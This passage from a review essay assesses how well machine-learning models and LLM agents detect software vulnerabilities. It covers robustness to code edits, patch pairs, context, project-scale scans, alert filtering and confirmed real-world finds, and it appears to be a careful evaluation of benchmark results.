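Renaming the array in `greet` doesn't remove the overflow, so a model that responds to the flaw should make the same prediction after the change. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) ran this kind of test on six fine-tuned models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder. They trained each model on CodeXGLUE, made the same harmless edit to every function in the test set, and measured accuracy again. They tried ten edits this way, and also tried picking one of the ten at random for each function.

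| Edit to the test functions | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding white space | under 1 on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters, or removing comments | about 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6, depending on the model |
| Pasting code from the training set into a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Defining an extra function and calling it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

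Averaged over all the edits and models, accuracy fell 2.5 points from 65.7%. A program that called every CodeXGLUE function safe would score about 54%, so the edits removed about a fifth of the models' lead over it. More verdicts must have changed than the average drop shows, because an edit that corrects a wrong answer cancels out one that makes a right answer wrong.

A common remedy is to make the same kinds of edits to the training data. Risse and Böhme tested this on CodeXGLUE and on VulDeePecker, a dataset of mainly buffer and resource-management errors.

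| Edit to the training functions | Edit to the test functions | Change in accuracy, CodeXGLUE | Change in F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One edit | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| The same edit | One edit | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| A different edit | One edit | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the same edit recovered most of the loss, but training on a different one made the loss worse.

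The likely reason is that each edit trains the model to ignore only one feature. If every training function, vulnerable or safe, has a pasted comment, the comment carries no information about the label and the model learns to ignore it. The model can still learn to use parameter order. The test functions then differ from the training functions in two ways, because they lack the edit the model was trained on and contain one it has not seen. That would explain why the scores fell below those of models trained on unedited code.

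Risse and Böhme trained the models only on edited functions. Mixing in the originals might work better. When they trained on a random mix of edits and tested on one they had left out, the models regained part of the lost accuracy. However, some of the edits are similar, such as the different ways of adding comments, so the mix often contained something close to the one left out.

### Testing the same models on patches

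Risse and Böhme also made the opposite kind of change, which removes the flaw and should therefore change the verdict. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, matches vulnerable functions in CodeXGLUE with their patched versions from FFmpeg and QEMU. It has about 13,100 pairs, but the team could confirm only 68 of 100 sampled functions as vulnerable. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

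| Trained on | Tested on CodeXGLUE | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A model that ignored the patches would score 50% on the pairs, so a score of 43.4% means that the models flagged the patched versions more often than the vulnerable ones. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so its flag rate was 41 percentage points higher on patched functions than on vulnerable ones. The models may have associated something that patches add, such as extra checks, with vulnerable code. Risse and Böhme copied the vulnerable functions from CodeXGLUE but extracted the patched ones from the repositories, so any systematic difference between the two sources could also have misled the models.

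Training on the pairs improved results on pairs but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by almost ten points. The models seem to have learned what distinguishes the two classes in each dataset, and little of that carried over to the other dataset.

#### Larger models

These six models are small by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on large models from 2025 or 2026. In an older study cited in *Real-VulLLM* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025), Ullah and colleagues found that small edits, such as renaming variables or adding a harmless library, led GPT-4 and PaLM2 to give wrong answers in 17% to 26% of cases. They also found that every model they tested sometimes reasoned correctly about the code and then gave the wrong verdict.

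For 2026 models, the closest evidence is about the prompt rather than the code. Changing the amount of security jargon in the prompt can change a model's verdict on the same function. Large models therefore probably still respond to some incidental features, but there is no good estimate of how often.

### What word counts can achieve

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* measures how well a detector can do from incidental features, without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, only on how many times each word occurs in a function. For `greet`, the classifier's input would show that `memcpy` appears once, but not what it copies or whether a check comes before it. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

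The last column below shows the best score a program could get by giving every function the same label, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Best published detector | Word counts only | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

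On BigVul, a classifier with no information about statement order came within ten points of the best detector. Copies shared between the training and test data and names that occur only in certain projects probably helped. On Devign, the F1 of 0.62 means little because flagging everything scores higher, but the accuracy of 63% is well above what a constant answer would achieve.

These results mean that a high score on BigVul is no evidence that a detector does anything more sophisticated than count words. They don't prove that the published detectors rely on word counts, and Risse and colleagues don't claim otherwise. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the 0.48 there must come from something else, perhaps the flaws themselves or other incidental features that a larger model can pick up.

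### Labels that depend on other code

Most researchers assume that a function's text is enough to label it as vulnerable or not. Risse and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% define vulnerability detection as classifying single functions.

To test the assumption, two of the researchers returned to the 300 functions from their label audit of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. For each of the 151 that were actually vulnerable, they asked whether a reader could identify the vulnerability from the function alone. They judged that a reader could not do so in any of the 151 cases, and had agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing them. The whole review took more than 150 hours.

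| What the vulnerability depended on | Functions |
|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 |
| The values that callers pass in | 64 |
| Global variables or macros | 9 |
| A type definition | 3 |
| The environment in which the program runs | 2 |

For example, a function in TensorFlow Lite (CVE-2021-29599) divides a size by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the function's callers, which may already reject that value.

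This is a strict standard. `greet` would also count as depending on its callers, yet most reviewers would ask for the missing length check without looking at any of them. A detector only needs to be right often enough, so it can use good evidence of a vulnerability in a function even when that evidence isn't proof.

The functions labelled safe weaken this defence. Risse and colleagues tried to invent surrounding code that would make each of 90 such functions vulnerable, for example a caller that passes a null pointer. They succeeded for 82, though they did not check whether such callers exist in the real programs. A detector that flagged every function that some caller could misuse would therefore catch all 151 vulnerable functions but also flag about 91% of the safe ones.

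That rule would classify the `greet` pair correctly if the length were the only thing a caller could get wrong. Most real functions take several inputs, and a patch usually adds a check for only one. The others remain unchecked, so the rule would flag the function both before and after the patch. This may be partly why so many models do the same.

All three datasets are mostly C code, and the sample did not include PrimeVul. But PrimeVul draws on BigVul and DiverseVul, and its stricter labelling rules do not select for functions that a reader can judge in isolation.

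### CVE-2024-41010

This Linux kernel flaw, mentioned earlier as an example from CWE-Trace, shows how little of a vulnerability may be visible in the function. Zibaeirad and Vieira use it to argue for giving models code from more than one file. The two relevant lines, with the fixes as comments, are:

```c
/* include/net/tcx.h */
bool miniq_active;                    /* fixed: u32 */

/* net/sched/sch_ingress.c */
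tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);    /* fixed: tcx_miniq_inc(entry) */
```

The second line marks a shared object as active, but the Boolean `miniq_active` can't record how many users the object has. Suppose two parts of the kernel share the object and both set the field to true. When one finishes, it sets the field to false, and the kernel can free the object while the other is still using it. The fix replaces the Boolean with a counter, which would go from two to one, so the kernel wouldn't free the object.

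A model given only the function in `sch_ingress.c` can't detect the flaw. Adding the type definition isn't quite enough, because detecting the flaw also requires knowing that the object can have several users. The fixed function, however, calls something whose name ends in `inc`, which suggests counting. A model could use that name to guess which version is newer without identifying the flaw.

Only three of the 151 cases above depended on type definitions, so this example is unusual. In 137 cases, the missing information was in code the function calls or in the values callers pass to it. A tool can often find that code automatically.

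### JitVul: callers, callees and agents

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo et al., 2025) tests whether such code helps. Its benchmark, JitVul, contains 879 CVEs from PrimeVul in 91 CWE categories, with at most ten per category. Each CVE comes with the vulnerable and fixed versions of the function, and each version has a matching copy of the whole repository. "Jit" stands for "just in time", since the task is to check a function when a commit changes it instead of scanning everything.

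The researchers gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the code in three ways:

- the function alone
- the function with the five callers and callees whose text is most similar to it
- the function plus tools for listing its callers and callees and reading their definitions, which the model could use as an agent before answering

They combined each of these with four prompts. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models got right.

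| Model and prompt | Function alone | With five callers and callees | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 15.0 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 4.4 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, both | 17.6 | 18.8 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, basic | 3.4 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 3.4 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 7.6 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
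| GPT-4o-mini, both | 11.8 | 4.7 | 14.3 |

Turning GPT-4o into an agent raised its pair-correct rate by 16.6 points over the basic prompt. Asking it to think step by step raised the rate by 14 points without showing it any code beyond the function. An agent also writes out its reasoning between lookups, so most of its gain over the basic prompt probably comes from the reasoning. The agent's lead over the best prompt that shows only the function is 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.4 points for GPT-4o-mini.

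The columns for the function alone and for the five callers and callees differ only in the code supplied. The extra code changed GPT-4o's rate by between −2.1 and +3.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's by between −7.1 and +1.5. Yildiz and colleagues suggest that picking callers and callees by similarity brings in irrelevant code, which seems plausible, since the caller that contains the length check for `greet` need not resemble `greet`.

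Yildiz and colleagues conclude that agents are better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from fixed ones, but their other figures make this doubtful. Precision was around 50% for every method. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, this means the models flagged both kinds about equally often, so the net scores must have been small.

The best agent, GPT-4o-mini with examples, got 20.2% of pairs right and had an F1 of 0.57. Flagging about 66% of functions at random, without reading the code, would give the same F1 and get about 22% of pairs right. Yildiz and colleagues also report that as the share of correct pairs rose, the share of reversed pairs typically rose too. The agents gave the two versions different verdicts more often, without clearly getting better at assigning those verdicts correctly.

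The models' explanations are consistent with this. In some cases, a model failed to identify the missing check in the vulnerable version, then described the check added in the fixed version as possibly inadequate. With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o-mini agent averaged 5.85 lookups for vulnerable functions but only 1.79 for fixed ones, even though the surrounding code is usually much the same.

### CORRECT: context chosen around the flaw

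Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) are far more optimistic in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They argue that models appear unreliable and insensitive to patches only because researchers test them without context.

The researchers' example is CVE-2017-7875, a bug in a function that joins pieces of a message. The function stores the total length in a 16-bit number, which overflows above 64 kilobytes, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end. The patch uses a larger type. When given the patched function alone, GPT-4o warned that the call reserving the memory, `erealloc`, might fail and return a null pointer. The standard version of the call can do that, but this project's version ends the program instead. An expert who had only the function could have made the same mistake.

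To fix this, Li and colleagues built CORRECT, a framework with 2,000 pairs from 364 projects. It supplies the functions that the target function calls, up to two levels deep, along with macros, type definitions and global variables. This shared context averages about 13,200 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the function itself. They tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs.

| | Function alone, verdict graded | Full framework, DeepSeek-R1 |
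|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50–55% for most models | 67% |
| Precision | 50–55% for nearly all models | close to 80% |
| F1 | 0.5–0.6 for most models | 0.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 got 37% of the pairs right. Its accuracy implies a net score of about 34%, far above anything in JitVul.

However, the framework uses knowledge of the flaw to write the prompt. Li and colleagues selected the context by following data and control flow from the statements involved in the known vulnerability. They marked those statements with a comment in the code and told the model to concentrate on them. They also flagged the parameters unrelated to the flaw and included its true CWE category in the prompt. For `greet`, the prompt would mention out-of-bounds writes and mark the line with `memcpy`. Someone scanning new code has none of this information, just as they have no patch for an undiscovered flaw to give to Phoenix.

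The scoring also changed. Under the full framework, a model judge grades the explanations much as in the OpenVul tests, so a warning about some other problem in patched code does not count as a false alarm. In the strictest mode, the model receives up to four rounds of feedback telling it to disregard such problems and look again. *VulInstruct*, a later detector, adopted this kind of evaluation on the grounds that a correct label can rest on spurious correlations. That is a good reason to grade explanations, but the two columns in the table now differ in the code supplied, the hints and the grading, so the 67% can't be credited to context alone.

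Li and colleagues describe CORRECT as a way to evaluate models rather than a detector, and the hints are legitimate for that purpose. The results measure how well a model can check a specific suspicion when someone has already gathered the relevant code. Even with that help, the best models missed about half of the vulnerabilities.

The framework also provides some evidence that models respond to patches. Li and colleagues read the explanations for 37 patched functions on which exactly one of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had raised a false alarm about the original flaw. In 29 cases, the explanation discussed the patch but wrongly concluded that it was insufficient. In the other eight, the explanation didn't mention the patch. These models were doing more than matching the general look of a function, though comments marking the relevant lines made the patch easy to notice.

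### Replacing the source code with its structure

More code can also distract a model. In June 2026, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026), in *Representation Matters*, compared ordinary source code with descriptions of its structure that static analysis produces automatically:

- A **syntax tree** lists the operations in the function and how they nest. For `greet`, it would show a call to `memcpy` with `len` as an argument.
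- A **control-flow graph** shows the order in which statements can run.
- A **dependence graph** shows which values and conditions each statement relies on. In the patched `greet`, it would link `len` to the new comparison and the comparison to the copy.

They converted these into text and gave them to one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, for 107 functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable. The table leaves out answers without a usable verdict.

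| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source code | 53.5% |
| Dependence graph | 69.0% |
| Dependence graph and source code | 65.7% |
| All three descriptions and source code | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | 80.4% |
| Syntax tree and dependence graph | 83.2% |

The best combination beat plain source code by almost 30 points. That gap is too large to be chance, even with only 107 functions and one answer per function. Stoltman and colleagues attribute the weaker results when source code was added to "context dilution", in which irrelevant text draws the model away from the evidence.

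Prompt length may explain part of the gap. Source-code prompts averaged about 34,700 characters, twice as many as structure-only prompts. The program shortened about 44% of them to fit the study's limit, compared with 11% of the structure-only prompts. It removed solved examples first, then code, so source-code prompts often had fewer examples and may sometimes have lost relevant lines. Stoltman and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are a confounding factor, but they also describe one source-code prompt that failed without being shortened.

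The study provides little evidence about callers and callees, because its structural descriptions cover only the target function. The prompts also named the CWE category to check for, and more than half of the functions involved integer overflows, where the decisive evidence is often a bounds check inside the function. The best combination was 85% accurate on integer overflows and 73% accurate on double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice. Prompts that combined source code with structure averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for source code alone.

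The result suggests that functions hold more usable information than models extract from plain source code. The finding would be stronger if another team reproduced it with several models, complete pairs and no named category.

### How much of the gap context closes

The evidence so far suggests that added context has a modest effect. When researchers changed only the code supplied, as JitVul did by adding callers and callees, the best gain was under four points. Lbath and Amini's detector lost 1.9 points without its added context, which is within the margin of error, and CWE-Trace found similar accuracy on single-function and multi-function samples. The large gains come from studies that also gave the model the type of flaw or its location. Context therefore narrows the gap at best, and did not close it even in CORRECT, which used static analysis to select code starting from the known flaw.

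Newer models may make better use of a project's code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 42% on PrimeVul pairs when it could search the repository, but a second agent also checked its findings, so the search may account for only part of that score.

Risse and colleagues instead suggest changing what a detector reports. A detector that declined to answer whenever the function alone was not enough would, on their evidence, almost never answer. It would be more useful to report the condition under which the function is unsafe. For the unpatched `greet`, that condition is a `len` of 24 or more, and a developer or a static analyser could then check whether any caller allows it. They consider a test that triggers the flaw in the real program stronger still, because it would show both that the function is wrong and that an attacker can reach it.

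## Scans of whole projects under study conditions

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the function and the model judged it. A project scan starts from a repository that may contain millions of lines. The tool has to choose which files to open and which possible flaws to investigate, so it can miss a flaw because it never read the code that contains it. It can also report nothing, or produce thousands of warnings that someone has to review individually.

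### Eleven tools on known vulnerabilities and live code

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared eleven tools on such scans. Four are traditional static analysers: CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer. Two are general coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other five are specialised detectors that combine a language model with a fixed procedure:

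- RepoAudit (C and C++) follows paths through the code from preset starting points, and a model reads the functions along the way.
- KNighter (C and C++) has a model turn past fixes into new rules for the Clang Static Analyzer.
- IRIS (Java) has a model list the functions that bring in outside data or do something dangerous with it. CodeQL traces data between them, and the model reviews the results.
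- LLMDFA (Java) has a model do the tracing as well.
- INFERROI (Java) has a model mark where the code opens and closes resources such as files, then checks the paths between those points with an ordinary algorithm.

The first part of the test has 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java, across eight CWE categories. The second part has the latest versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, such as the Linux kernel's sound code. Nobody knows how many flaws this second set contains. The agents' prompts named the category of weakness to look for, which made the task easier than an open-ended search.

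The table shows the specialised detectors' results with GPT-5.4. Some totals are smaller because not every tool covers every category.

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found | Known Java flaws found | Wrong warnings, live C/C++ code | Wrong warnings, live Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 of 110 | 99 of 155 | 9% of 22 | 32% of 22 |
| Claude Code | 65 of 110 | 127 of 155 | 74% of 54 | 82% of 77 |
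| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 | – | 95% of 414 | – |
| KNighter | 0 of 110 | – | 96% of 270 | – |
| IRIS | – | 33 of 105 | – | 79% of 268 |
| LLMDFA | – | 1 of 39 | – | 100% of 10 |
| INFERROI | – | 33 of 50 | – | 96% of 352 |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 | 22 of 155 | 86% of 729 | 77% of 100 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – | 86% of 345 | – |
| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 | 100% of 40 | 93% of 329 |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 | – | 86% of 631 |

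Claude Code found 72% of the benchmark's known vulnerabilities, Codex 62% and CodeQL 14%. Some of the agents' success could come from training data that included the vulnerabilities and their fixes, since both were public. Li and colleagues turned off internet search and found no sign in the session logs that the agents relied on CVE records, but a model can recognise code from its training without mentioning it. The benchmark also has no patched versions, so it doesn't show whether the agents would stop reporting a vulnerability once it was fixed.

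A newer model did little to improve the specialised detectors' recall. IRIS found 43 vulnerabilities with GPT-4 but only 33 with GPT-5.4, though with fewer false alarms. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found none of the 50 known memory leaks and Codex found 34. Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors' fixed procedures limit them more than the models do.

### What the tools missed

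In one of the missed leaks, a function allocates a message by calling `nlmsg_new` and then returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, for functions that allocate memory, but neither recognised `nlmsg_new` as one. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to the agent either not knowing what the project's own functions do or never examining the place where the code calls them.

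To test this explanation, they gave four tools a correct list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 0 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Codex | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

CodeQL, which uses no language model, gained the most. Nearly half of Codex's lead over it on these leaks therefore came from identifying which functions allocate memory. A written list can also supply this information, but someone has to write one for every project. The rest of the lead remains because CodeQL's standard rules mostly follow memory held in local variables and often miss memory stored inside a larger object.

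### How the live warnings were judged

On live code, the number of warnings ranged from none to the 6,345 that CodeQL raised on the multimedia project GPAC. About three-quarters of those 6,345 were about missing null checks after calls to functions that, by the project's conventions, never return null.

Li and colleagues took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, for a total of 6,442. They gave Codex each warning along with the repository, and Codex labeled the warning "true" or "false". People then checked 621 of these labels, up to five of each kind for each tool and repository, and agreed with 94% of them. Adjusting for how common each kind of label was gives an estimated accuracy of 98%.

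That is accurate enough for the main finding. Codex labelled 5,896 of the warnings (92%) as false, so even if a few percent of the labels were wrong, the traditional analysers and specialised detectors would still look unreliable.

The evidence is weaker for Codex's own false discovery rates, which are the lowest in the study at 9.09% for C and C++ and 31.82% for Java. Each rate is based on only 22 warnings, of which two were false for C and C++ and seven for Java. With so few warnings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29% for C and C++ and from 14% to 55% for Java. Codex also labelled its own warnings as true or false. The human check should have covered most of the 44 warnings, which reduces this concern, but if three C and C++ warnings labelled true were actually false, the rate would rise from 9% to 23%.

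Overall, 20% of Codex's warnings were wrong, about the most that a quarter of the surveyed Microsoft developers would accept. No other tool had a false-warning rate below 74% in either language. But 14 of Codex's 35 correct warnings were about memory or resource leaks, many of which may not be exploitable. The warnings were also judged correct or wrong by reading the code, not by triggering the flaws.

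Claude Code raised three times as many warnings as Codex, but fewer were correct (28 against 35). Claude Code used its tools almost twice as often per project, but only 21 times per warning, compared with 32 for Codex. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex investigates each warning more thoroughly, but the difference per warning mostly reflects how few warnings Codex reported.

### Causes of the false alarms

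Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 355 warnings and grouped the errors under eight causes. Codex then assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false warnings. People checked 425 of these assignments and found 88% correct.

| Cause | All tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Took harmless code for something relevant to a vulnerability | 3,734 (63%) | 43 (42%) |
| Did not follow the data into other functions or files | 861 (15%) | 20 (19%) |
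| Overlooked a check, clean-up step or similar safeguard | 543 (9%) | 19 (18%) |
| Followed a path that the program cannot take | 401 (7%) | 15 (15%) |
| Other | 357 (6%) | 6 (6%) |

The totals reflect IRIS more than language models in general. With GPT-4, IRIS alone produced 1,640 of the 3,734 errors in the first row. It treated Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value, as a dangerous operation. The sorting procedure also checked for this cause first and stopped at the first match, which makes the category larger.

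Access to the repository isn't enough to prevent false alarms. In one case, Claude Code reported that a function could fail without releasing memory, but the function's caller, which Claude Code could have read, releases that memory when the function fails.

### Cost and coverage

Codex averaged $5.38 and 15 minutes per project, and Claude Code averaged $9.67 and 13 minutes. Among the specialised detectors, RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged $173 and reached $1,248 on one project, while LLMDFA took more than a day on average. The traditional analysers have no model fees, and Semgrep usually finished within a minute.

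Reviewing the agents' warnings costs more than running the scans. If each warning took 15 minutes to review, a reviewer would need about 33 hours to confirm 28 flaws among Claude Code's 131 warnings, and 11 hours to confirm 35 among Codex's 44.

The agents are cheap partly because they skip most of the code. The average project in the study has about a million lines, or roughly 10 million tokens at ten tokens per line. Codex's average input was 2 million tokens, including anything it read more than once, so it read at most a fifth of the code.

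An agent's findings also vary from one scan to the next. *Antaeus* (2026) ran several agents three times on the same projects. On average, each agent recovered a confirmed vulnerability in under 60% of its runs. The paper's own detector, which analyses every function on its list, did so in over 85% but raised more false alarms. Li and colleagues ran each model-based tool only once, so a second scan could find a noticeably different set of flaws.

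Newer models may do better, especially on narrower tasks. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 5 found 59%, and GPT-5.6 with a security plug-in found 47.5%. Reviewing a single change narrows where the agent has to look, so these figures would probably be lower for a full scan. *VulnGym* (2026) tested agents on complete repositories with 408 labelled vulnerability entries and found that they were still limited, both at finding flaws and at tracing how an attacker could reach them.

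### RealVuln and its deliberately vulnerable programs

Language models also did better than traditional analysers in *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026). *RealVuln* tested 15 scanners on 26 small Python web applications with 676 hand-labelled vulnerabilities and 120 traps, pieces of code that look unsafe but aren't. Working as an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 50% of the vulnerabilities, and 78% of its warnings were right. Semgrep found 17.5%, and 20.5% of its warnings were right.

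These applications exist to teach security or to serve as targets in hacking competitions. They have about 20,000 lines in total, or one vulnerability for every 30 lines, which makes high precision much easier to reach than in ordinary software. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code ran the same Sonnet model, and only 21% of its warnings about live projects were correct. The languages and prompts differed too, but the density of vulnerabilities probably explains much of the gap. The applications are also public, and Pellew and Raza acknowledge that the models had probably seen some of them in training.

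Pellew and Raza sell Kolega.Dev, the scanner they rank first. It found 81% of the vulnerabilities, but 61% of its warnings were wrong. It leads on their preferred score, F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. On F1, it ranks sixth, behind five general models. Their own figures therefore contradict their claim that specialised scanners beat general models under every weighting. The other specialised scanner in the test found less than 8% of the vulnerabilities.

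The advantage of general models over rule-based tools is better supported, because it holds whichever score is used. It was largest where the scanner has to trace outside data into a database query or system command. For database queries (SQL injection), recall was 95% for general models and 32% for rule-based tools.

### Models that check an analyser's alerts

Another option is to search for flaws with a static analyser and use the language model only to check its alerts. The analyser covers the whole project with little computation and gives the model a line, a type of weakness and often the path that the data takes. CORRECT gave models similar hints but took them from the known flaw, whereas these come from a tool that a developer could use in practice.

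*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) tested this on CodeQL alerts. On 58 alerts from seven Java projects, GPT-5 identified false alerts, rather than vulnerabilities, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 91%. It dismissed 32 of the 35 false alerts and none of the 23 real ones, which would reduce the share of false alerts from 60% to 12%.

The sample is small and uneven, since 29 of the 35 false alerts came from two projects that had no real alerts. On 1,974 alerts from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of artificial Java programs, the best model had about 98% precision but only about 85% recall. The paper's claim that precision and recall both stay above 90% therefore holds only for the small sample.

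Much of GPT-5's success came from what the prompt contained. Given only the alert and nearby code, it scored an F1 of 0.62 on the 58 alerts. Adding the full data path from CodeQL, notes on the type of weakness and a checklist raised this to 0.96. Iranmanesh and colleagues added all three at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) separated the factors more carefully. It tested several ways of having Claude Sonnet 4 check 50 CodeQL alerts, 22 of them false, on C and C++ code whose fixes were newer than the model's training data.

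| Set-up | False alerts recognised |
|---|---|
| One prompt with the reported file | 8 of 22 |
| One prompt with every file the full agent had read | 8 of 22 |
| Agent limited to one turn | 9 of 22 |
| Agent that cannot open other files | 10 of 22 |
| Full agent | 21 of 22 |

The gain came from letting the model search, read and search again, since supplying the right files made no difference by itself. This fits the JitVul results, where adding callers and callees to the prompt hardly helped. However, many of these alerts were easy to settle with a search. Of the 14 alerts that the full agent judged correctly and the one-turn agent did not, 12 depended only on whether the program ever used a certain variable.

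Filters can also discard real vulnerabilities. On the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang's best agent reduced the share of safe programs flagged from 98% to 6%, but it dismissed 22% of the real flaws. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injections and 84.5% of the weak hashing cases, where a program protects data with an outdated algorithm. On 50 alerts from real Java projects, the set-up that Xiong and Zhang highlight recognised 93% of the false alerts, but the published rates imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged.

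Results from industry look better. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used 433 alerts from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent, covering only three common types of bug. Methods that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alerts and kept most of the real ones. The model-based methods cost at most $0.12 per alert.

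A filter can't recover a flaw the analyser never reported. CodeQL found 37 of Li and colleagues' 265 known vulnerabilities, so even a perfect filter would miss the other 228. People can also remove many false alerts without a model. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) rewrote CodeQL's Java queries, eliminating 409 of 500 false alerts and keeping seven of eight real ones.

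### How far models trust the analyser

An analyser can wrongly report that code is safe or that it is vulnerable, and models respond differently to these two errors. *Trusting the Tool* gave models PrimeVul functions with notes from a purpose-built analyser, some of which had been falsified. In the `greet` example, a false assurance would be a note that the unpatched version checks `len` before the copy, and a false alarm would be a note that the patched version lacks this check.

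True notes raised accuracy by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models that the researchers used to confirm their first results. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. When a false alarm claimed that a check was missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it.

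One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually refute a false assurance but often didn't do so unless asked. Showing it the results of this separate check raised its accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

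Alert filters mostly receive alarms, which models tend to check. But the DeepSeek model also rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns when asked to verify them, and a filter could dismiss real vulnerabilities in the same way. False assurances matter more when an analyser reports to the model that a value is safe or a path impossible. These effects may differ in size with commercial analysers and whole projects, since the experiment used single functions and constructed notes.

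### Scans compared with function-level tests

In whole-project scans, as in function-level tests, models raise false alarms because they overlook a check or a caller. They do this even when they could open the file that contains it. Specialised detectors also do poorly outside the tests their developers designed, just as fine-tuned models do on unfamiliar datasets.

The biggest difference is how rarely an agent flags safe code. REVA flagged 40% of patched functions when it had to judge each one, while Codex raised nine false alarms in 25 million lines of live code. Assuming 20 lines per function, that is a false positive rate below 0.001%, far lower than the 0.025% needed by a detector that catches every flaw in the imagined project of 100,000 functions. Codex's rate is low partly because it left most of the code unread and reported very little, which a model can't do in a function-level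 test. Nobody knows how many flaws Codex missed.

Better models account for some of the progress, since agents can work out what a project's own functions do without being given a list of them. But comparisons that keep the model fixed also show large gains from search tools, repeated lookups and an analyser's data path. Running the program can add a further check. *Revelio* (2026) looks for possible memory errors in a repository and then tries to trigger each one. In a test on 100 known vulnerabilities, it found more than Claude Code with Opus 4.7 or Codex with GPT-5.5, at a similar cost and with no false positives. This works well for memory errors, where a crash is clear evidence. It is harder to apply to a missing permission check, because the program keeps running normally and detecting the flaw requires information about who should have had access.

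## Reports from use on real software

In the studies described so far, researchers judged whether a warning was correct. When a tool reports a flaw in software that people use, the software's maintainers judge the report and change the code if they agree. Such fixes have become common since 2025 and are the strongest evidence that language models now find real vulnerabilities.

### Discoveries that developers confirmed

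Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, writes regularly about the vulnerability reports it receives, so the public record of them is unusually full. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for unknown vulnerabilities, reported a flaw that curl confirmed and published as CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called it the first report to curl in which AI seemed to have found a security problem accurately, though he couldn't tell how much of the work people had done.

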